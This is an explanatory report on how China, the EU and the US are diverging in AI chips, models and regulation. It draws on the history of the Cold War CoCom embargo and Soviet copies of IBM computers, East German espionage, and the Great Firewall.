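# Fragmented AI futures: how China, the European Union and the United States could diverge in capability and regulation

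## What it means for AI to divide by region

Artificial intelligence (AI) divides by region when China, the European Union (EU) and the United States come to have different chips, models, rules and levels of capability. This division is under way but far from complete. American law restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, Chinese companies design replacements, and the EU has a general AI law with no federal equivalent in the United States. But developers worldwide download Chinese models, and Europeans pay to use American ones. Diplomatic groupings have also formed around the two largest producers. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and chip supply chains, in December 2025, and China and its partners founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026.

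Analysts call the deliberate reduction of technological ties between countries decoupling. Complete decoupling would mean two or three separate versions of everything, from factory tools to chatbots. So far decoupling is partial. Governments have cut some ties, but some layers of the technology remain connected. How far governments can go depends largely on what is being exchanged, because customs officers can hold machines at a port but don't check the files people download from the internet.

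### The AI stack

An AI service rests on several layers of technology, which engineers call a stack. A simple version has six: chip-making machines, chips, data centres, models, applications, and the rules that govern them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes 14 layers and 137 elements that a country might supply.

The machines that make chips are at the bottom of the stack. The most important is the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, and Caixin Global points out that neither the United States nor China can build advanced chips without them. A product or step that so few suppliers control is a chokepoint, because withholding it stops everyone further along the supply chain. Lithography machines are also about the easiest part of the stack to police, because they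 are enormous, a factory buys only a few, and the maker knows every customer.

Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. The research group Epoch AI covers five large designers in its *AI Chip Sales* database: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Chips can also be counted. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch AI estimates each country's holdings from customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished chip to its memory and casing. Chips are harder to stop than lithography machines because a smuggler can carry a valuable load in an ordinary crate.

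Data centres hold the chips and supply them with power and cooling. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A customer in Warsaw can rent a chip in Virginia over the internet. Customs officers can't block such rentals, so a government that wants to stop them has to work through the data centre's owner, who can check customers and close their accounts.

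A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that are set during training. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Their developers usually keep the file on servers they control and sell only the use of it, which lets them refuse customers. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, without access to the stronger model's file. Open-weight release and distillation are both forms of leakage, which is the passing of capability across a barrier by copying, smuggling, espionage, publication or the movement of people.

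Applications are the programs people use, such as a chatbot on a phone or a tool that drafts a bank's letters. Many companies make them, often using another company's model. A state can order app shops and network operators to block an application, which keeps out most of the public but is less effective against determined users. Rules are the final layer, and the one each state controls most fully on its own territory. They also reach abroad, since a foreign company that wants to sell in the EU must follow EU law wherever its engineers work.

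The question of who controls a layer can have two answers, because a company may have its headquarters in one country and its factory in another. Liu and Turobov found that companies headquartered in Switzerland held nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounted for one. Vietnamese companies held one position, while activity in Vietnam accounted for four, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign firms. They add that neither a headquarters nor local activity by itself gives a government control. A company can ignore its home government's wishes until a law compels it to comply, and a factory is of limited use to the host country if the designs and spare parts come from elsewhere.

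### Divergence in capability, in rules and in access

Regions can diverge in capability, rules and access. Capability is what a region's own developers can build. Rules diverge when a product that is legal in one region is illegal, or needs changes, in another. Access is what people in a region may use, whoever built it. Regions can diverge in one of these but not the others. For example, the same American model can be on sale in two regions under different legal duties, so that only the rules differ. Access can also be much wider than capability. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people use AI in nearly 150 countries, while two countries control most of the infrastructure.

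Two measures distinguish capability from access. The production gap is the number of months by which a region's own best model trails the world's best. It is counted from the date when any model in the world first performed as well as the region's current best. The access gap is the number of months by which the best model that people in the region are allowed to use trails the world's best.

China's best model on the testing company Artificial Analysis' index, for example, is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 points. Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2026, scores 50. The frontier had therefore passed China's present level by September at the latest, so the production gap in early December was at least two months. It was longer if an earlier American model had already reached 46.

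The EU has a large production gap and almost no access gap. Its best model, Mistral Large 4 from the Paris company Mistral, scores 26 on the index, ten points below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model. But French customers can buy the world leader on the index, Claude Fable 5.2, much as American customers do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes it as the company's most capable generally available model.

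The two gaps also change at different speeds. Closing a production gap takes chips, money, skilled people and usually years. An access gap can open within hours, because access depends on permission from the seller and the seller's government. Caixin Global notes that one leading American developer briefly cut off access to its frontier systems in 2026. Where people are allowed to use only domestic models, the access gap is at least as large as the production gap.

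### Why "the West" is not one unit

The United States and the EU differ on almost every measure of AI in 2026, though writers on AI often group them as "the West" and set them against China. The term had a clearer meaning in the Cold War, when it referred to an alliance that coordinated its embargoes. The United States has most of the chips and the leading models. The EU has neither, but it has ASML and the AI Act, which Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* calls the first comprehensive binding legal framework for the technology.

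The EU and the United States also have different interests. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that the second Trump administration mainly sees allies as "export destinations" and gives too little weight to their own interests. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, within weeks of adopting a package of laws meant to make it less dependent on foreign technology. It is unclear whether it can keep up both efforts. Treating the EU and the United States as one bloc would hide this tension, as well as the most lopsided relationship of the three, in which the EU is a large market that buys its frontier AI from an ally. Statistics for "Europe" also need care because they often include the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020.

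### Where the regions stand in late 2026

The table compares the three regions on the quality of their best model, their share of the world's AI computing power (or "compute") and private investment in AI. The model scores are from version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, as listed in the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, *Kimi* and *Mistral*. The American and Chinese compute shares are from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which counts the chips that have ended up in each country since 2022. The nearest figure for the EU is from MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data.

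| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model and its index score | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | Mistral Large 4: 26 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |
| Share of world AI compute | about 10% | under 5% | 72% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $6.8 billion (EU funds in local firms) | $285.9 billion |

The models' ranking is more reliable than the gaps between their scores. The index combines nine tests, with equal weight for office work, coding, science and general knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests on 27 October, the best American model's lead over the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. Stanford's AI Index, which uses a different measure, put the American lead over China at only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, according to Quartz. The scores also cover only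 models that developers have submitted for testing, and they do not reflect price. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting costs $26.54 per task on the index, against $3.68 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $2.06 for Mistral Large 4. The index also omits robotics, a field where China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

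The compute shares are estimates, and some owners prefer to hide how much compute they have. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Other estimates of China's share are higher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures by electrical power, gives 11%, and the MUFG chart gives 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in an Epoch AI dataset as a lower bound, since they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

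Measuring each region's share by where chips are located does not show who uses them, either. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, and some of the capacity in Europe is foreign-owned. Yurieva gives the example of Sines, Portugal, where Microsoft and the British company Nscale are building a very large AI campus. The campus will raise Europe's share of the world's compute without giving any European government or developer control over that compute.

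The investment row is the weakest of the three. The American and Chinese totals come from Stanford and leave out public money. This omission matters most for China, where state "guidance funds" channel government capital into favoured industries. It changes little for the United States, where Stanford HAI counts a total of about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. The EU figure covers what private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU put into local AI companies, so it excludes American money invested in Europe. The same EU firms put $6.21 billion into AI companies in the United States that year, nearly as much as they invested at home.

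### What drives the regions apart and what ties them together

Most of the pressure towards division comes from governments. Export controls, which forbid sending a good, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons without a licence, leave the target country with weaker products and a strong reason to develop its own. Industrial subsidies pay for domestic versions of things foreign suppliers already sell. Their aim is usually technological sovereignty, the ability of a state or union to keep essential technology running without another power's permission. Market rules can lead a company to change a product for one region, delay its launch there or not launch it there at all. Censorship blocks foreign services whose answers a government cannot control, as China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, has long blocked websites. Data rules require companies to keep certain records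 inside a country, so they have to run separate servers there.

Most of the ties between regions are older than the policies that divide them. Researchers publish their methods, and a laboratory on another continent can try them within days. Open weights let people elsewhere run a finished model, which is how the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi came to run on computers worldwide. Trade also connects rival countries. Allianz Trade's *AI is rewiring global trade* estimates that goods AI depends on made up 15% of world trade in 2025 and that China was their largest exporter. Skilled people take their knowledge with them when they move abroad, although far fewer AI specialists now move to the United States than once did. Staying connected to a large network is also valuable, because each new member makes the network more useful to the rest.

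These forces affect some layers more than others. Caixin Global expects hardware to split into two separate families while models continue to cross between them, and argues that no export regime can contain model capabilities. That is convincing for the model files, but less so for what people can do with them, because a downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in July, is far too big for an ordinary computer, and a company that wants to run thousands of copies needs a data centre full of chips. Hardware restrictions cannot keep a model out of a country, but they can limit how many copies run there and how fast.

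## Cold War computing: the Western embargo and the Soviet copies of IBM machines

The longest test of hardware restrictions began in 1949, when the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Until 1994 its members restricted sales of advanced computers, and the machinery for making them, to the Soviet Union and other communist states. Soviet planners responded by copying American computers, chiefly those of IBM, then the dominant manufacturer. The copies worked, but they arrived years after the originals and in much smaller numbers. There is still dispute over how much of that delay came from the embargo and how much from the Soviet economy itself.

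### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members kept shared lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without permission. The lists covered weapons, nuclear technology and industrial products with possible military uses, including many computers. No treaty bound the members. Each government wrote the lists into its own law, licensed its exporters and pursued its smugglers. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that of the 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports, the resale of goods by a foreign buyer. They add that the early lists often made no strategic sense and even included typewriters.

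A government that wanted to sell a listed product could ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could block. Exceptions made the embargo easier to accept for countries whose companies saw the Eastern bloc as a large new market, but they also gave the bloc access to Western designs. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), Western authorities approved the export of a number of IBM System/360 computers to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them. The CIA noted in *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) that Soviet organisations that bought IBM machines legally could also take part in SHARE, the club in which IBM's customers exchanged programs.

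The United States was stricter about factories. In the early 1970s it refused an American firm permission to export two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disk packs. Other members of the embargo were less strict, and France reportedly sold the Soviet Union two complete factories for printed circuit boards.

Governments mostly overlooked evasion when they found it. Galeev and Sastry identify only one case that led to a strong American response, the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools that CoCom banned. Japanese paperwork described the tools as older models not on CoCom's lists, and Norwegian paperwork described the shipments as spare parts for a civilian plant. The equipment helped make Soviet submarines quieter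 and so harder to track. The United States responded with trade sanctions, whose severity Galeev and Sastry attribute partly to American worries about Japan as a commercial rival.

### The decision to copy IBM

Soviet engineers could design fast computers. According to figures the CIA collected, the BESM-6, from a domestic line of scientific machines, added two numbers in 1.1 microseconds, compared with 1.3 for a large IBM System/360 model. But factories and planning offices needed reliable machines that could sort records and share programs. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet computer for such work, ran for about 20 hours on average before failing, compared with several hundred for American machines. Programs written for one Soviet model generally did not run on another. Users had also modified their machines so freely that two computers of the same model could be incompatible,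 as the CIA reported in *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977).

In 1967 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers passed Resolution 1180/420, which made foreign computers part of a plan to expand Soviet production quickly. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, treats this as the turning point and calls it the "make-or-take" decision, a term borrowed from the historian Anne Fitzpatrick. By 1969 the planners had settled on copying IBM's System/360 and had recruited Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland to help. The copies were officially called the Unified System but were better known as Ryad, Russian for "series". The bloc's main effort in general-purpose computers now followed IBM, although the Moscow institute behind the BESM machines went on to develop its own Elbrus and built a handful a year.

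The Soviet Union had good reasons to copy IBM's computers. IBM had spent about $5 billion on a family of machines that differed in size and price but ran the same programs. A compatible copy would save much of the cost of design, give the whole bloc one standard, and let Soviet users run IBM's large library of software. Where Soviet factories fell short, users could import IBM machines or compatible printers and disk drives. CIA analysts judged the concept sound.

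Some Soviet specialists opposed the plan because they found copying degrading. The partner countries joined reluctantly, since several had licences to build Western-style computers that were not compatible with Ryad. Poland's Odra machines, built under a British licence, were already a success. Copying also caused a delay, because work could not start until the original existed. When Ryad computers entered serial production in late 1972, IBM was already selling the System/370, the successor to the machines they copied. The CIA predicted in 1973 that Soviet industrial practice would keep the copied design fixed while the American design continued to develop.

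### What copying produced

The first Ryad computers came about three years behind schedule. Soviet planners had apparently hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 a year by 1975, but the CIA estimated that the whole bloc built 886 that year. A senior planner had hinted at a total of 12,000 to 15,000 from 1971 to 1975. The CIA put the bloc's actual total for those years at about 1,700, which was 10 to 15 percent of the number expected. The bloc's factories eventually built more than 15,000, but this took decades.

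The machines also fell short of their specifications. Designers had planned for the ES-1030, a mid-sized model, to run at 100,000 operations per second with 512,000 characters of memory, but a typical machine ran at 60,000 to 70,000 operations per second with 128,000 characters. Yet according to Soviet sources, 300,000 people across the bloc worked on the programme, at a time when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000.

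The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical documents, some public and some secret, had been more useful to the Soviet bloc than IBM's hardware. Soviet chips ran at different speeds from IBM's, which made IBM's microcode (the lowest-level instructions, which control the circuits directly) practically useless, so Soviet engineers had to write their own. Adapting IBM's operating systems took the bloc about as long as IBM had needed to write them. The commands stayed in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

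Published designs could also mislead. For the ES-1050, one of the largest Ryad models, Soviet engineers used circuit boards with 12 layers, in line with Western articles that praised multilayer boards. American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar circuits, because each extra layer meant more faulty boards. The CIA suspected that the Soviet team had read the praise but missed the later disappointment with these boards. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked. Engineers who work together share this kind of experience, but Soviet engineers had little contact with the people they were copying.

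East Germany came closest to a true copy. Its engineers dismantled and measured an IBM computer part by part, which took at least 7,000 man-years of scientific and engineering work. The resulting ES-1040 was reliable and ran an unmodified IBM operating system. East Germany also had better access to West German components and advice than its partners did.

Even so, the bloc as a whole did not narrow IBM's lead. In both the first and second Ryad generations, Soviet models reached customers seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Copying kept the Soviet Union behind because each new generation had to wait for IBM's. By then the bloc had invested so much in Ryad factories, programs and training that changing course would have been very expensive.

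Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister in the industry that led the project, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". Cappiello largely agrees, but the judgement is hard to test because original Soviet designs would have been made in the same factories. A shortage of good integrated circuits, the chips that combine many transistors on one piece of silicon, did much to delay Ryad, and it would have delayed a modern Soviet design too.

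### How far behind the Soviet Union was in 1985

In its 1985 assessment, which it released to the public in 2010, the CIA measured the American lead by counting the years between the first delivery of an American civilian product and the first delivery of a Soviet product that did the same job. The lead ranged from at least three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The table gives the agency's estimates for individual products. The figure for supercomputers is based on the first American delivery in 1976 and the CIA's view that no Soviet equivalent would appear before 1985.

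| Product | American lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

These dates understate the American lead, because a first delivery counts the same whether a factory goes on to make ten units or ten million, and whether or not the product is reliable. The analysts thought that accounting for volume and quality would add several years to the lead, including about four for mainframes. The production gap between AI models has the same weakness, since it leaves out how many copies a region can run.

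Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, on fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or about 60,000 to 600,000. Low output also slowed improvement, because Soviet factories made too few chips to find out quickly which production steps ruined the most of them. American manufacturers credited much of their own progress to what they learned from making chips in large volumes.

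The agency gave a long list of reasons for the lag, and they were overwhelmingly domestic:

- Central planning could not adjust when a design changed, so new products ran short of components.
- Secrecy kept institutes ignorant of one another's work, and they duplicated it.
- Managers had quotas to meet, which they often met at the expense of quality, and little to gain from risky new products.
- Design institutes and factories coordinated badly, and some products needed a second design to suit the plant that would make them.
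- Officials feared that widespread computers would loosen the state's control of information.
- Ministries quarrelled with one another, and customers got poor installation, late repairs and no way to report faults.

The embargo is not on the list, but that does not prove it was harmless, because some of its effects could be mistaken for domestic failures. In 1973 the CIA had reported that CoCom was hindering Soviet purchases of machinery for making integrated circuits, and a shortage of these circuits was delaying Ryad. The 1985 analysts also expected further Soviet progress to depend heavily on Western and Japanese technology, whether bought or stolen.

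### A Japanese factory and a metric chip

A factory could achieve little without the industry around it, as one purchase shows. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete plant from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on a grid of wires. This memory cost around a dollar per bit when most alternatives cost pennies or less. But it kept its contents without power and withstood radiation, which made it attractive for military use. American engineers had put it in missiles.

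The sellers handed over the plated-wire memory plant in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, in December 1976. It could in principle make 120 million bits of memory a year, more than the plated-wire plants in Japan. According to the CIA, it made fewer than 8 million bits, or about one megabyte, in its first 18 months, which was less than 5 percent of its capacity. Soviet suppliers had delivered base metals too poor for the process, and the Japanese machines were not at fault. The Japanese firm gave up plated-wire memory in the same year that it delivered the plant.

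A much smaller mismatch came from units of measurement. The pins of an American chip were a tenth of an inch apart, or 2.54 millimetres, which Soviet metric standards rounded to 2.5 millimetres. On a small chip with seven pins along each side, the six gaps put the last pin 0.24 millimetres out of place, and a technician can bend it into an American socket. A 40-pin chip, the size Intel used for its 8080 processor, has 19 gaps along each side, so the error grows to 0.76 millimetres and the chip no longer fits. A Soviet copy could therefore match an American chip electrically, pin for pin, and still need its own sockets and circuit boards instead of those already sold for the original.

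### What espionage contributed

Software was easier to copy than hardware. The CIA estimated that if Soviet agents obtained a single microprocessor, a team of engineers would need one to four years to work out how to make it, whereas a novice could start copying a program immediately. But a copied program is useful only on a machine that can run it, as the slow adaptation of IBM's operating systems showed.

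East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, left an unusually complete record of what got through the embargo. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the records to estimate what stolen information was worth to the East German economy. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes the data in detail. From 1968 to 1989 the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants. Companies could request material, and in November 1986 the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for samples of a one-megabit memory chip and documents about it. In 1988 informants delivered manufacturing information and chips.

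The two economists used the Stasi's own keywords to sort the information into 16 industries. For each industry they calculated the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, a measure of how much output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether the gap narrowed more after a larger inflow of stolen information, allowing for patents and the initial gap.

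A simple correlation could mislead, because the Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made separate estimates from informants who were already active in 1970, before any such targeting, and from the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple correlation. They also tested whether the stolen material affected West Germany's productivity gaps with 18 other developed countries, which never received it. They found no effect, apart from a weak result for Luxembourg.

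Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Even with espionage, East German productivity was only roughly 35 percent of the West German level in 1989, according to the working paper's figures. Without it, the level would have been about 30 percent.

Most of the benefit came from a small part of the intelligence. Stasi evaluators graded about 40 percent of the items and rated only 2.8 percent of those "very valuable". In the working paper, these items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the many "average" and "valuable" ones had no detectable effect. Items with low grades, however, also showed some effect. With more than 8,000 items arriving in a typical year, few could be both new to East German engineers and usable in their factories. Espionage also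 helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers knew how to use the information.

Computing shows the limits of theft most clearly. About two-thirds of the items of stolen information that could be matched to an industry concerned computers, electronics and office machines. Yet West Germany's productivity lead in that industry grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. In the study's simulation, the lead would have reached 562 percent without espionage. Spying slowed East Germany's relative decline in this fast-moving field but could not reverse it. Theft also displaced original work, as East German industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents.

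### Whether the embargo worked

Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". The embargo was meant to preserve a military lead, and the Soviet Union never closed the gap in computing. The CIA believed that weak computers had made Soviet planners cancel, delay or scale down some military systems that needed very fast calculation, probably including missile defence. CoCom also made it hard to buy complete factories for integrated circuits, the product that Soviet industry needed most.

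Cappiello argues that the controls did more damage than their designers realised. In 1967 the United States relaxed its policy to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Within months Soviet leaders moved resources away from their own computer research. In her account, years of restriction had widened the gap with the West, and the partial opening then made foreign technology look cheaper, which left Soviet computing dependent on its adversaries. The timing is consistent with her argument but does not prove it. Soviet planners already faced incompatible machines and expensive research, and either problem could have led them to copy IBM machines without any change in American policy.

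The main objection to the view that the embargo worked is that the Soviet Union made poor use of the technology it obtained. Even with IBM's designs, it needed years to produce an inferior version, and it supplied its modern Japanese factory with bad metal. Galeev and Sastry themselves describe archives that show a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee bidding against one another for the same IBM computer. They also concede that CoCom's results were mixed even under nearly ideal conditions.

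The shortage fell mainly outside the armed forces. The CIA thought that high-priority projects had enough computers and that other users, including the Soviet Union's allies, went without. Soviet missile designers coped with unreliable parts by installing three computers where American designers used one.

The evidence best supports a combination of two causes. The embargo made Western technology more expensive and slower to arrive, especially chipmaking machinery, and the Soviet economy got little out of what did arrive. A country that made better use of smuggled, licensed and copied technology would have suffered much less under the same embargo.

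### How far the comparison with China holds

China may be such a country. In the 1950s it faced its own Western embargo, under a committee called ChinCom whose rules were stricter than CoCom's, but it had no computer industry to protect then. It is now one of the world's largest manufacturers, and it faces American controls on chips. Galeev and Sastry name three advantages China has that the Soviet Union lacked.

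Unlike Soviet computer makers, Chinese companies sell electronics worldwide. The CIA counted more than 200 Ryad exports between 1972 and 1977, but most went to Eastern Europe and almost none to buyers who had a free choice. Galeev and Sastry therefore overstate only a little when they say that Soviet computers rarely crossed even the borders of the Eastern bloc. Soviet chip-makers lacked the large sales that pay for research and give manufacturers production volume to learn from.

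China can also recruit experts more easily than the Soviet Union could. The Soviet Union gained a great deal from two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, but such arrivals were very rare. Chinese firms have recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, along with graduates of leading universities around the world. These recruits bring the practical knowledge that the designers of the ES-1050 could not get from articles.

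China's third advantage is that it can answer an export ban by withholding rare earths, a group of metals that chip-makers and many other manufacturers use. The Soviet Union had no comparable leverage over the Western computer industry.

The alliance imposing the controls has also changed. CoCom was in place before transistors transformed electronics in the 1950s, so its members had the lead and the organisation from the start. The United States now has to assemble a coalition while the competition is already under way, from countries that do a lot of business with China.

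Some Soviet weaknesses have Chinese counterparts. Galeev and Sastry point to companies and local governments that have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, much as Soviet ministries competed for IBM machines. The Chinese government is trying to correct this by coordinating the provinces in a "unified national market". The comparison is closest for the equipment that makes chips. Soviet engineers could study an IBM computer but struggled to buy a complete factory to make its circuits. Chinese engineers can likewise download an open-weight model or distil a stronger one, but cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines.

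## National internets in China and Russia

During the Cold War, Western governments withheld computers that the Soviet Union wanted. China and Russia have since built barriers to keep out foreign internet services that many of their people want. Both governments have split off the internet's upper layers (the applications and the rules for what may appear in them), but neither has replaced the shared technical standards underneath, which still let data move in and out of both countries.

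### Three kinds of fragmentation

People who warn that the internet is breaking up often mean different things. Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016) distinguished three kinds of fragmentation in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum. Technical fragmentation occurs when conditions in the infrastructure stop systems from exchanging packets, the small units into which computers divide data. Governmental fragmentation occurs when state policies prevent certain uses of the internet, such as reading a foreign newspaper. Commercial fragmentation occurs when business practices prevent such uses, for example when a video service shows a film only in some countries.

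Drake and colleagues describe technical fragmentation as fragmentation "of" the internet, while the governmental and commercial kinds mostly occur "on" it. A state that blocks Facebook changes what people can reach, but the network still works as before. But the categories overlap, because a government can also interfere with the infrastructure by cutting the country's international connections.

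The scholar Milton Mueller objects to the word "fragmentation". In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, he argues that the internet has always been a federation of separate networks, each of which decides what traffic to admit. The networks share rules for formatting, addressing and routing data, above all the Internet Protocol (IP). A country that abandoned IP would lose easy contact with everyone who kept it, so Mueller expects attempts at a technical break to keep failing. He prefers the term "alignment" for governments' efforts to make a global network fit national borders. He thinks alignment destroys much of the value of a global space for trade and communication.

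In 2019 Huawei and several Chinese partners asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, to develop a new set of internet protocols called New IP. Huawei argued that existing protocols would not cope with future uses such as holographic calls, or with linking very different kinds of network. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the engineering body that maintains the existing protocols, replied that it could meet such needs by improving them and that a competing set would make networks harder to connect. Critics also feared that New IP would give state-owned operators finer control over users. The ITU did not adopt it, and China's networks still use the existing Internet Protocol.

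The failure of New IP supports Mueller's argument, although it shows only that no country was willing to accept the disadvantages of leaving on its own. The base layer was never perfectly uniform either. For instance, the two versions of IP now in use cannot communicate directly. Vint Cerf, who helped invent the protocol, said in dotmagazine (2023) that the uniformity of the original design "has become broken".

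### How the Great Firewall works

The Great Firewall has operated since 2003 under China's Ministry of Public Security. A few state-owned companies run the country's international connections, so most foreign traffic passes through a small number of points where equipment can inspect it.

The firewall can interrupt a connection at several stages. A browser first looks up a site's numerical address in a directory, and the firewall can return a false one. If the browser already has the right address, the firewall can discard all packets sent there. The part of a request that names the site is often unencrypted, so the firewall can read it and send both computers a forged signal to end the connection. It can also slow a site until people give up.

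The Chinese state relies on companies to censor domestic sites. They delete forbidden material themselves because publishing it could ruin their business, and China has since extended this kind of control to AI services. The firewall blocks publishers that Chinese officials cannot punish. In a draft of *The Impact of Media Censorship*, the economists Chen and Yang (2018) counted 12 of the world's 100 busiest websites and 9 of its top 20 news sites among those blocked.

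Most of the large American platforms became unavailable in mainland China within a few years. China blocked YouTube, Facebook and Twitter in 2009. Google moved its mainland search service to Hong Kong in 2010 after a dispute over hacking and censorship, and mainland users later lost access to almost all its other services. China blocked Instagram in 2014.

People have always been able to get around the barrier. A virtual private network, or VPN, encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad, so the filter cannot detect which site they are visiting. In the mid-2010s only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for such tools, although many were cheap or free. The government could have disrupted them far more than it did. Chen and Yang think it held back because businesses needed them, and note that it cut off some of the cheaper services during politically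 sensitive weeks.

### Protection or a large home market

By 2017 all ten of China's most visited websites were domestic. The firewall does not fully explain this, because several Chinese companies had beaten foreign rivals before it blocked them. The shopping site Taobao drove eBay out of the market in the mid-2000s, when eBay was freely available. Baidu was well ahead of Google in Chinese search before Google left. WhatsApp remained usable in mainland China until 2017, by which time Tencent's WeChat had more than 900 million users.

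Chinese internet companies had a market of over 700 million users who shared a written language, and they designed their products for local habits. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, stayed available in China but did not reach the top ten, which suggests that avoiding a block was not enough for a foreign company to succeed. In Russia, the search engine Yandex and the social network VKontakte similarly outgrew their American competitors at a time when Russians could also use the American services.

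Evidence also suggests that protection mattered. Domestic sites held only four of the top ten places in Hong Kong, five in Taiwan and three in South Korea, none of which had a comparable filter. The comparison is imperfect because these markets are much smaller than China's and could support fewer large companies. But some of the American platforms that did well there would probably have reached the top ten in China too without the filter.

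The reasons for Chinese companies' success seem to differ by product. Market size and local knowledge account for much of it in shopping, search and messaging. Protection from foreign competition probably mattered more in video and public social media, where American platforms offered a worldwide audience that no Chinese company could match. Weibo, a service much like Twitter, opened in August 2009, a few weeks after China blocked Twitter. A smaller country that copied the firewall could protect its companies in the same way, but they would not have as large a domestic market.

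### What Beijing students did with uncensored access

People who can cross such a barrier may not want to. Chen and Yang (2019), in the published version of *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by giving university students in Beijing a free way around the firewall.

The researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship and randomly gave about two-thirds of the rest an 18-month subscription to a fast VPN-like service that normally cost $25 a month. To encourage some of the students to read foreign news, they sent them newsletters about blocked news sites for two months. For another two months, these students could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in four quizzes, with answers found on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The service logged which foreign sites its users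 visited, and surveys measured what all the students knew and believed.

Only 55 percent of the students who received access without encouragement activated it. By comparison, 86 percent of those who won a subscription to a Chinese video site activated theirs within a week, so low interest in free offers does not explain the lower rate. Of the students who activated their access, fewer than 5 percent regularly read foreign news.

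The quizzes led students to read more, while the newsletters had little effect. During the quiz period, encouraged students who had activated the service spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and read far more in weeks with big stories that Chinese media did not cover, such as the Panama Papers leak. About 23 percent of the encouraged students later paid to renew their access.

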